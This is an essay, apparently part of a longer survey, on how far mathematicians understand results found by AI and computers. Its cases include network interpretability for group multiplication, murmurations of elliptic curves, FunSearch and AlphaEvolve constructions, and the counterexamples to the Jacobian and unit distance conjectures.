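Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on this table and others like it. They concluded that the networks use representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the members. On their account, a network that receives a and b looks up their matrices and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the matrix of c's inverse. When c is right, the product is the identity matrix, and the trace (the sum of the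 diagonal entries) is as large as possible. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm reduces to the one with waves. They knew of no earlier description of the general algorithm. In their main S₅ network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found the matrix multiplication only for the simplest representation, whose matrices are just 1 and −1. Almost every neuron instead sorted permutations into cosets, the equal-sized blocks formed when a group is divided up using a smaller group inside it.

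To see how this works, suppose someone shuffles five cards twice, and we want to know whether the card that starts in place 1 ends in place 5. It does if, and only if, the place where the first shuffle puts that card matches the place from which the second shuffle moves a card to place 5. A neuron can test for this match by adding. For the first shuffle, it gives each place a different value from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. For the second, it reverses the signs, so the two values add to zero only when the places match. All the first shuffles that send the card to the same place form a coset, and the neuron treats them alike. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and ending places, and the answers together determine the combined shuffle.

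In this account, a single neuron misses half of the mismatches because it passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. If that is a handicap, the account makes the odd prediction that replacing each sum with its absolute value should improve a network that has already finished training. This change cut the average loss over 128 networks from about 2 in a million to less than one in a trillion. Stander and colleagues argued that the coset account also fits most of the evidence for representations, and reported that they could not replicate the rest.

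Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined, and a structure that connects them. One representation of S₅ uses 4×4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. A neuron's value depends on where the matrix sends one of these points, which explains why each neuron involves a single representation. The permutations that send the point to the same place form a coset, so the neuron has the same value for every permutation in that coset.

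Their account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest suitable set of points has five members for the first representation and ten for the second, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

To test the three explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about the networks. Trying all 14,400 inputs establishes a network's accuracy, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of them, and the researchers could not extract a useful guarantee from the representation account either. A failed guarantee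 is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Their own explanation also failed for roughly half of the networks, many of which turned out to have gaps or irregularities that it did not cover.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since proved that training on the full table of any finite group drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (one that doesn't split into smaller ones) with probability one. Their theorem covers two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs, and these differ from the networks in dispute. It supports the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues saw, but it does not show that a network multiplies the matrices, and as stated it does not require the small sets of points that produce cosets.

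A similar disagreement had arisen over modular addition. Some networks seemed to add angles, as described above, a method researchers named the clock. Others seemed to average two points on the circle, a method they named the pizza. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron narrows the answer down to a block of numbers, and the blocks overlap at the right one. When the modulus is a prime such as 113, there are no exact blocks, so the neurons use approximate cosets, which are runs of numbers that lie close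 together once each wave has reordered the circle. McCracken and colleagues found this procedure in networks with up to four layers.

The original dispute was partly about vocabulary, since the same neurons showed both patterns. The substantive disagreement was about how the neurons work together, and Chughtai and colleagues had treated the crucial step in that process as a black box. Interventions helped settle this less than one might hope, because Wu and colleagues repeated some of Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got results in the same direction.

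A careful reader can come away from a network with correct mathematics that the network doesn't use, which is a difficulty for microscope AI. Chughtai and colleagues proved that the representation algorithm works, and that is true whether or not any network runs it. Its origin may not matter to somebody who just wants a new algorithm, but it should matter to somebody who wants to know what the machine has discovered. Both camps also described the network with textbook concepts they already knew.

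### Waves among elliptic curves

Nobody knew the answer in advance in the case of murmurations. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² + y = x³ − x. Its rank is 0 if it has finitely many solutions in fractions and a positive whole number if it has infinitely many. Mathematicians have no general method for computing the rank. Counting solutions modulo a prime p, where only remainders after division by p matter, is much easier. The number aₚ is p + 1 minus this count, which includes one extra point "at infinity". The curve above has 17 solutions modulo 11, so a₁₁ is 12 − 17 = −5.

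In 2020 Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver trained classifiers that predicted rank accurately from these numbers, but they did not know why it worked. Quanta Magazine's *Elliptic Curve ‘Murmurations’ Found With AI Take Flight* (2024) reports that Lee asked an undergraduate, Alexey Pozdnyakov, to find out. Pozdnyakov took the curves with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000 (the conductor is a measure of complexity built from the primes at which a curve behaves badly). For each prime p, he averaged aₚ separately over the curves of rank 0 and those of rank 1, then plotted the averages.

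The averages formed two waves that rose and fell as p increased. Number theorists had expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions, which would keep the rank 1 average below the other. The four of them published the finding in *Murmurations of elliptic curves* (2022), named after the shapes of flocking starlings. Andrew Sutherland, who helps run the database they had used, computed more than a billion curves and found that the waves kept their shape at larger scales.

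The discovery was partly luck. The database happened to list curves by conductor, and in most other orders the waves would have vanished. Experts also usually rescale aₚ, which makes the waves much smaller, but Pozdnyakov hadn't learned to do that.

Murmurations were read out of a network only in a loose sense. A question about a classifier prompted the search, but the waves appeared in averages that anyone could have plotted without one. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) says that the key step was choosing how to represent and average the data, and that no highly complex model was needed. Saliency, which had helped with the knots in 2021, does detect murmurations, but its signal comes mostly from Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists already used to estimate rank. According to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, a later team looked inside a network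 that predicts rank and found both the waves and the sums, in proportions that shifted during training. The waves were therefore probably only part of why the classifiers worked.

Mathematicians quickly proved results for related objects. In October 2023 Nina Zubrilina, then a doctoral student at Princeton, proved an exact formula for the murmurations of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but as *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) notes, the forms that correspond to curves are a thin subset of those the formula covers. An average over all the forms therefore need not describe the curves. Other mathematicians proved that murmurations occur in further families, and Quanta Magazine quotes Peter Sarnak, Zubrilina's supervisor, as saying that a new paper appeared every week.

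*Murmurations and explicit formulas* (Cowan, 2023) gives an intuitive reason for the waves. An established formula expresses the numbers aₚ in terms of the zeros of a function attached to the curve, and each zero contributes a wave. If similar curves have zeros in similar places, the waves don't cancel when averaged. Cowan checked this on a family of simpler objects whose zeros have no clear structure and found no murmurations. But Cowan ignores an error term that nobody understands, so the argument isn't a proof.

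The pattern that Pozdnyakov plotted has been the hardest to prove. In *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025), Will Sawin and Sutherland call the prospects for even a partial result "grim" when curves are ordered by conductor, because almost no statistical theorems exist for that ordering. They instead order curves by height, which depends on the size of the numbers in the equation, and state a conjecture for that case. According to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), the plain average does not show the waves under this ordering, so one must first average each curve over a range of primes. People can explain murmurations fairly well and have reused the idea widely, but the original observation has not been proved.

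### Larger networks

Engels and colleagues found that language models also arrange weekdays and months in circles, which the models use for modular arithmetic, such as finding the month four months after November (cited in Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Xeno-Interpretability*).

Researchers can't examine every neuron in larger models by hand, so they often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal numbers as combinations of a few "features". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks whether the model uses these features or whether they are merely coordinates that make it easier to describe. Known theorems guarantee finding the right features only when those features combine in sufficiently varied ways, and the features in real networks tend to occur together. This is a practical concern, because extracted features scored no better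 than random combinations in the PatternMiner test described earlier.

In these cases, no one derived a new theorem about numbers or groups from the weights alone. The representation algorithm comes closest, but Chughtai and colleagues needed existing representation theory to recognise it and prove that it works. Earlier inspection of weights suggested the new theorem about how training selects representations, but that theorem is about networks.

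Olah guessed that networks would become easier to read as they approached human ability, then harder to read beyond it as their concepts became "alien". Pierucci and colleagues consider this possibility for language models. They point out that researchers might find a pattern inside a network, switch it on and off and measure its effects without having any human concept for what it means. They call such patterns xeno-representations.

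Pierucci and colleagues argue formally that a network's internal states have more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no description. This is true of an idealised network whose states vary continuously. A real network runs on a computer and has finitely many states, so a long enough list could describe any property of them, though perhaps not usefully. The argument also doesn't show that a trained network uses any of the indescribable properties, which Pierucci and colleagues accept is an empirical question.

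It would also be hard to recognise a xeno-representation. Stander and colleagues noticed early on that parts of their networks concentrated on particular representations, but they could not explain why. They were able to interpret the pattern only after they saw in a histogram that one neuron's values were nearly constant on each coset of a subgroup with 20 members.

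## Does an example found by machine show why it works?

A single example can settle some mathematical questions. Euler's conjecture on sums of powers implied that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can confirm this with a calculator, but the equation doesn't show why Euler was wrong.

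A construction is an explicit object whose existence settles a question. AI systems are good at finding constructions, partly because a computer can score every attempt. The result is usually easy to verify too. Whether anybody learns something from a construction depends on the form it is in and on what people do with it.

### Sets with no three points in a line

A cap set is a collection of n-digit strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which no three form a line. Three different strings form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. For example, 00, 11 and 22 form a line, and so do 01, 12 and 20. Mathematicians call n the dimension, and the problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension.

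In dimension 1 the three strings 0, 1 and 2 form a line, so the largest cap set has two members. In dimension 2 the largest has four, for example 00, 01, 10 and 11. Strings that avoid the digit 2 never form a line, so dimension n always has a cap set of size 2ⁿ. That gives eight in dimension 3, but the largest has nine. The largest sizes in dimensions 4, 5 and 6 are 20, 45 and 112, and nobody knows the exact answer beyond that. In dimension 8 the record stood at 496, according to *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). *X-evolve* (2025) estimates that checking every set of 512 strings would involve about 10⁷⁷⁹ candidates.

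*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for a short program that builds an object, rather than for the object itself. For cap sets, people wrote a fixed outline that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that does not complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns the priorities. If this function gives every string the same priority and ties go to the smallest string, the outline picks exactly the strings without a 2, of which there are 256 in dimension 8.

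FunSearch improves this function in a loop:

1. It draws two earlier programs from a database, favouring those that are short and scored well.
2. A language model receives both, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by the heading of an empty version 2. It writes version 2.
3. An evaluator runs the new program and measures the cap set it builds. Programs that crash, take too long or break the rules are thrown away.
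4. The others go into the database with their scores, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch divides its database into separate populations so that one mediocre idea cannot take over. Every four hours it wipes the worse half and restarts each with a good program from a surviving population. It used a fast language model rather than a strong one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little knowledge of the problem and mainly supplied varied programs, with an occasional good idea. After about a million samples, FunSearch had a program that builds a cap set of size 512 in dimension 8, though only four of 140 runs reached that size.

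### Reading the program

A list of the 512 strings would have settled the question just as well, but the program also contained a clue to the set's structure. Its priorities depended on whether a string had the same digit in matching positions counted from the two ends. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction based on these reflections, and noticed that it resembled the Hill cap, the largest possible set in dimension 6, with 112 elements.

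The connection became much clearer in November 2026, when *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* applied a reflection to a classical cap set of size 236 in dimension 7 and got one of size 1,104 in dimension 9, where the record had been 1,082. The new set has three parallel layers, with 512, 80 and 512 members, and both outer layers are FunSearch's set in different coordinates. So the machine's example turned out, almost three years later, to be a layer of a larger set that people could build from an older example. The same idea also led to a record in dimension 11.

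Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows than about the record in any one dimension. In dimension n, its size is roughly Cⁿ, where the constant C is at most 2.756. Lower bounds on C come from admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. Each string of 0s, 1s and 2s in an admissible set determines which small sets to combine, and a condition on every three strings prevents lines in the result. Yves Edel used this method in 2004 to show that C is at least 2.2173, and Fred Tyrrell raised the bound to 2.2180 in 2023.

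FunSearch found a recipe with 12 columns that gave a bound of 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they saw that it treated the 12 columns as four groups of three. They then checked the recipe and found that rotating the three entries within any group leaves it unchanged, so they told FunSearch to look only for recipes with this kind of symmetry. With 12 columns, choosing one row now fixes as many as 81 rows, which let the search handle much bigger recipes. One with 24 columns raised the bound to 2.2202. Reading the code therefore led to a larger improvement than the program had made by itself.

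People used the symmetry to decide where to search, but it does not explain why symmetric recipes should be good, and the best recipes may not be symmetric. Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that symmetric solutions are rare and that FunSearch is biased towards them because a symmetric object takes less code to describe.

The same bias is the main reason a reader can learn more from a program than from a list. The recipe with 24 columns has 237,984 rows, while the program that generates it has only a few lines. A program that short must exploit some regularity, and a reader can look for it. The list contains the same regularity, but nobody is likely to spot it among so many rows. Language models also learn from code that people wrote, so their programs tend to follow human habits, which helps the reader.

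A readable program can still apply to only a single case. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), which used FunSearch on the permutation graphs described earlier, warns that programs evolved for a fixed set of cases tend not to generalise well to others. *X-evolve* raised FunSearch's lower bound on C to 2.2203 in 2025, and *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) cites another lower bound that Eric Naslund announced in September 2026.

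### A formula for many primes and a table of heights

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in 2025. It evolves whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines long, and needs thousands of samples from a language model instead of millions. Its best-known early result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The textbook method takes 64. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the previous record of 49 came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

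In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, using it in two modes. In search mode, it evolves programs that hunt for a good object within a time limit, each starting from the best object so far. The final object may come from a long chain of these programs that people can rarely make sense of. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that builds a good object for every size, and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but success gives people a general pattern to study. They found that AlphaEvolve generalised better when they showed it solutions only for small sizes.

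Kakeya sets show generalizer mode at its best. Take three-dimensional space with coordinates modulo a prime p, which has p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a whole line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible. For every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The set has an explicit description in terms of the squares modulo p. Google's reasoning system Deep Think proved the formula, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean. The formula slightly improves an earlier bound that had the same first two terms.

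In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof revealed a link to elliptic curves, which explains why the set's size is not a simple polynomial in p. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand. They also found that AlphaEvolve's set matched a published construction, up to trivial changes, except on a three-dimensional slice. AlphaEvolve had not been given that publication, although it may have been in the training data of its language models.

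A related problem asks for Nikodym sets, in which every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve produced a set built from complicated surfaces that Deep Think had difficulty analysing. Mathematicians replaced these surfaces with simpler ones and some random choices, and got a better result than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record. Tao wrote up this result separately. The final theorem uses very little of AlphaEvolve's construction, but people understood that construction well enough to improve on it.

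Suppose someone picks two numbers independently from the same distribution on an interval of length 1/2 and adds them. The problem is to choose the distribution that gives the sum's distribution the lowest peak. If every number in the interval is equally likely, the sum's distribution is a triangle with a peak of height 2. A distribution proportional to 1/√x, where x is the distance from one end, lowers the peak to π/2, or about 1.571. It is easy to see why this does well, because the sum's distribution is level over the lower half of its range and then falls. Some mathematicians once conjectured that it was the best possible.

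Step functions, which are constant on each of many short intervals, do better than the formula. A numerical search over them had already lowered the peak to 1.50992, and AlphaEvolve in search mode found step functions that lower it further, at a cost of a few dollars. Each is a list of heights whose peak a computer can confirm instantly, but the list contains no explanation comparable to the level stretch in the formula. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also used a step function to improve a bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem.

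There may be nothing more to understand here, since the best function might have no simple description. No one knows how close these tables are to the optimum, because the best proven lower limit is only 1.28. But people can sometimes understand what search mode finds. On the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, it found objects regular enough to inspire another paper by Tao.

### A map that sends three points to one

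A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns as many new ones, each given by a polynomial. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A second polynomial map, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v), undoes the first.

The Jacobian determinant of a map is, roughly, the factor by which the map stretches a small region around a point. In the example it is 1 everywhere. For the map that squares a number x, it is 2x, which is zero at x = 0. Squaring folds the line there and sends both 1 and −1 to 1. If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its determinant must be a nonzero constant. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The claim that it does became known as the Jacobian conjecture, and Stephen Smale included it in a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century.

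On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map sends (x, y, z) to three new numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The second point is easy to check by hand. Since xy = −3/2, the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two outputs come to zero in the same way. Checking the determinant means multiplying out the derivatives until only −2 remains, which is tedious by hand but immediate with a computer. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies the map in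 Isabelle, another proof assistant, and Lean versions appeared the same day. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though it is still open in two.

At first, nothing seemed to explain the formulas. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that they look like "a massive miracle". The determinant of a map of this degree could have more than a thousand terms, and all but one have to vanish. That is far more conditions than the map has coefficients to adjust.

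Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that people could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Andrew Blumberg of Columbia was blunter in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), where he imagined Moses coming down the mountain with a tablet that says only that cancer can be cured. Smale had thought the problem important because of what people would learn by solving it.

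### The story behind the map

An explanation of the example appeared within days. Tao's version starts with the cubic polynomial (s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3), which can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor is the linear one. So the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one sends several inputs to the same output and has no inverse.

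Near any one input, however, the map can be reversed, as long as the linear and quadratic factors have no root in common. Suppose the linear factor was s − 1 and the cubic changes slightly. The cubic's roots also move slightly, and the factor to take out is still the one whose root is near 1. Under this condition, the map is reversible near every input but not as a whole, as a counterexample requires.

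The last step is to reduce the number of variables to three. A linear polynomial in two variables, as + bt, has two coefficients and a quadratic one has three, for a total of five. Doubling one factor and halving the other doesn't change the product, so Tao removes that freedom by requiring the resultant of the two factors to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when the factors share a root, so this requirement also prevents them from sharing one. Fixing one coefficient of the cubic product then leaves three dimensions of inputs and three of outputs.

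But the inputs now form a curved space inside five dimensions, and the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space. For most choices of what to fix in the cubic, these two spaces are different. But if the fixed coefficient is that of s²t, a polynomial change of coordinates flattens the curved space into ordinary three-dimensional space. Writing the multiplication in the flat coordinates gives Alpöge's formulas, apart from trivial changes.

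The three points above fit this description. Their common image corresponds to the cubic s²t − t³/4, which factors as t(s − t/2)(s + t/2). The first coordinates of the points, 0, 1 and −1, are the coefficients of s in the three possible linear factors t, s − t/2 and −s − t/2.

Tao could confirm the flattening by calculation but did not have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. Van Dobben de Bruyn (2026) provided one in *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* by proving a general theorem about when removing certain surfaces from a larger space leaves ordinary flat space. The flattening had looked like luck, but the theorem shows that it works if and only if a particular plane touches the curve of perfect cubes at some point without following it too closely.

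Van Dobben de Bruyn used no AI, but credits the first geometric explanation to Andy Jiang, who found it with AI and posted it one day after the counterexample. AI therefore helped people understand a result that a machine had found, although several mathematicians soon worked out their own versions of the explanation. David Speyer described the map as sweeping out the tangent lines of a plane curve. A point can lie on more than one tangent to the same curve, so such a map can reach it more than once.

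Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. In an invertible polynomial map, no component can factor, so a map with a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant and a component that factors is a counterexample. An old theorem rules out the simplest such component in two variables, x + x²y. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) therefore tries x + x²y + x³z in three variables. He makes the other two components as simple as possible and solves for the unknown coefficients one power of z at a time. The result is essentially Alpöge's map.

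This derivation needs only calculus and algebra, but it benefits from hindsight. Van den Essen chose the starting point after a former student remarked that the third component of Alpöge's map factors, and had at first assumed that such a polynomial was too much to hope for. The derivation shows that a person could have found the map, but not that anyone was about to find it.

Others extended the example. One day after Alpöge's post, a mathematician named Gallagher gave an infinite family of counterexamples. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gave counterexamples in every higher dimension. Some of these are three-dimensional counterexamples with extra variables added, but Gao showed that four explicit maps, in dimensions four and five, cannot be obtained from Alpöge's or Gallagher's maps in this way, even up to equivalence. *Alpöge's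 counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) used Alpöge's map to find explicit counterexamples to a conjecture about differential operators that was known to be equivalent to the Jacobian conjecture.

People showed the outward signs of understanding this result within about three months, using concepts such as factoring, resultants and tangency that are much older than the conjecture. The explanation might partly satisfy Blumberg, since it identifies a common algebraic operation that can be reversed locally but not globally. It does not settle the two-dimensional case.

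### Many points at distance one

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The question became one of the best known in discrete geometry. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n.

Erdős saw that a grid can have many more pairs at other distances. A grid point has four neighbours at distance 1 but twelve at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 puts those twelve neighbours at distance 1, so a large grid has almost 6n pairs. Multiplying primes such as 5, 13 and 17, which are sums of two squares, gives distances at which a grid point has even more neighbours. The number of pairs then grows faster than any fixed multiple of n, but more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. Erdős conjectured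 that no arrangement has essentially more pairs than this. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Its proof shows that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nine mathematicians published a shorter version with their own comments, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

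The construction generalises Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b) can be treated as the complex number a + bi. In this number system, the prime 5 splits into two mirror-image factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length 1, so adding it to a point moves the point by one unit. Every prime that splits this way offers a choice between two factors, so each additional prime doubles the number of combinations. Erdős in effect kept the number system fixed and used more and more primes, but large primes need a large grid, which cancels most of the gain.

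OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. It used number fields, which are larger systems of numbers with their own primes and factorisations. As the fields grow, an ordinary prime splits into more and more mirror-image pairs, and the number of elements of length 1 can grow exponentially with the number of pairs. But factorisation in such fields is usually not unique, which rules out some of the choices, and the whole numbers of the field may be spread too thinly. Both problems could grow fast enough to cancel the gain, but a theorem from the 1960s by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich provides an infinite tower of fields in which they stay under control.

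Each whole number in the field has f complex coordinates. The construction scales these numbers suitably, takes all those that fit into a box, and keeps one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. The number of points grows at most like Aᶠ, and the average number of neighbours at distance 1 grows at least like Bᶠ, for fixed A and B greater than 1. The extra ε arises because Bᶠ is a fixed power of Aᶠ.

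The restated proof takes a few pages and assumes a graduate course in algebraic number theory. The model had used several ordinary primes and delicately balanced their number against the size of the fields. After reading its proof, Will Sawin saw that one prime is enough, and the published example uses the prime 101. Alon and colleagues call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. The gain in their example is tiny, with ε about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, because they did not try to optimise it. Sawin later raised ε to 0.014, according to *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026).

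### Why had nobody found it?

Sawin gives the most specific answer. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick another number field and take larger and larger sets of points in it. This gives Erdős's bound again for every field, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The bound improves only when the size of the box stays fixed and the degree of the field grows. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields, but only from families of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" with too many choices to keep track of.

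Most people also believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that the experts who read the machine's counterexample could have found one themselves in about the same time if someone had brought them together to look for it, but nobody had a particular reason to do so. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert rebuild it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to let the fields grow while the primes stay bounded. Gowers suspects that the list would be fairly short even if an expert needed a few more hints. Arul Shankar called the argument very "human", though extremely ingenious.

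This suggests that the model combined known ideas with unusual persistence, and that people who knew the number theory soon understood the result. They can also say where the idea stops working. Sawin tried to adapt it to the related question of how few different distances there can be between n points. There each prime contributes a factor only slightly above 1, instead of doubling the count, and this gain is smaller than the loss from making enough primes behave as required.

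Thomas Bloom, who runs the website on Erdős's problems, judges an AI-generated proof partly by whether it has taught people something new about the problem. Bloom's answer for this proof is "a moderated yes", because it shows that deep number theory is more useful for such questions than people had suspected. Bloom expects number theorists to look for other geometric problems where it applies. Several experts told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer mathematically. Such a proof would probably have needed new geometric tools, which the counterexample does not contain.

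## Were the long computer proofs of earlier decades ever understood?

When a computer proves that no object of some kind exists, people have only the proof to study, with no construction to examine. The best-known computer proofs from before language models are of this kind. The oldest dates from 1976, so mathematicians have had decades to turn it into something they understand. The others are about thirty and ten years old.

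### Four colours

Every correct proof of the four-colour theorem follows a strategy that Alfred Kempe introduced in 1879, before computers existed. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. Removing one of its countries leaves a smaller map, so four colours are enough for the rest. If the removed country has at most three neighbours, a colour is left for it.

Now suppose the missing country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it. If no chain of adjoining red and green countries connects the red neighbour to the green one, swapping red and green along every such chain from the red neighbour turns it green and frees red for the missing country. If a chain does connect them, it forms a closed loop with the missing country that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. No blue and yellow chain can then connect those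 two, so swapping blue and yellow on one side of the loop frees one of those colours for the missing country.

Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, so only the case of five remained. Kempe thought more swaps would settle it. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found that the proof failed because the swaps can leave two adjoining countries with the same colour.

Later mathematicians replaced the single country with larger clusters. A cluster is reducible if swaps like Kempe's can always turn a colouring of the surrounding map into one that extends over the cluster. The smallest counterexample therefore cannot contain a reducible cluster. According to *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024), Birkhoff proved the first nontrivial cluster reducible in 1913. A complete proof needs a list of reducible clusters, at least one of which must appear in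 any counterexample.

To show that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians give each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, the total charge is 12 by Euler's formula. They then move charge between nearby countries according to fixed rules. This doesn't change the total, so at least one country ends up with a positive charge. The hard part is choosing rules and clusters so that every country with a positive charge has a cluster from the list nearby.

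Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-color theorem used a list of 1,482 clusters, and a computer checked that each was reducible. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas needed only 633, and mathematicians accepted their proof immediately, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). Georges Gonthier later produced a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, which Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) dates to 2005. Cook writes that everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true but still lacks a satisfying proof. Thomas's *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* calls the result "not yet fully understood".

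Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) used a much longer list of more than 8,200 clusters in the newest proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, because they wanted a faster way to colour maps. The 1997 proof guarantees one place where a program can simplify the map, so the program has to simplify, search again and repeat, which takes about n² steps for n countries. Inoue and colleagues proved that every map has many such places that don't touch each other, and that their number grows in proportion to the map's size. A program can therefore remove a fixed fraction of the map at once, which reduces the total to about n log n steps. For a million countries, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

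To find enough places, they had to look in flat regions, where every country has six neighbours and the charge is zero. Earlier proofs had ignored these regions. The new analysis covers more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods, which their programs sort into manageable groups. All the checks take a couple of hours on 256 processor cores.

Inoue and colleagues intend people to read and verify everything except the running of the programs. They use a computer where the code is easier to understand than the same case analysis done by hand, and nobody needs to read the list of clusters. A reader can therefore understand why the theorem follows if the programs produce the stated output, but not why the programs produce that output.

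Mathematicians understand more than they did in 1976, even though the list has grown. They can say where reducible clusters occur and have used this to colour maps faster. Large maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, also have flat regions, and the team is now trying to extend its methods to these maps. But every correct proof so far needs a computer to check the cases. Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that he would like a proof without one and "will never stop thinking about that".

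### A short proof without a story

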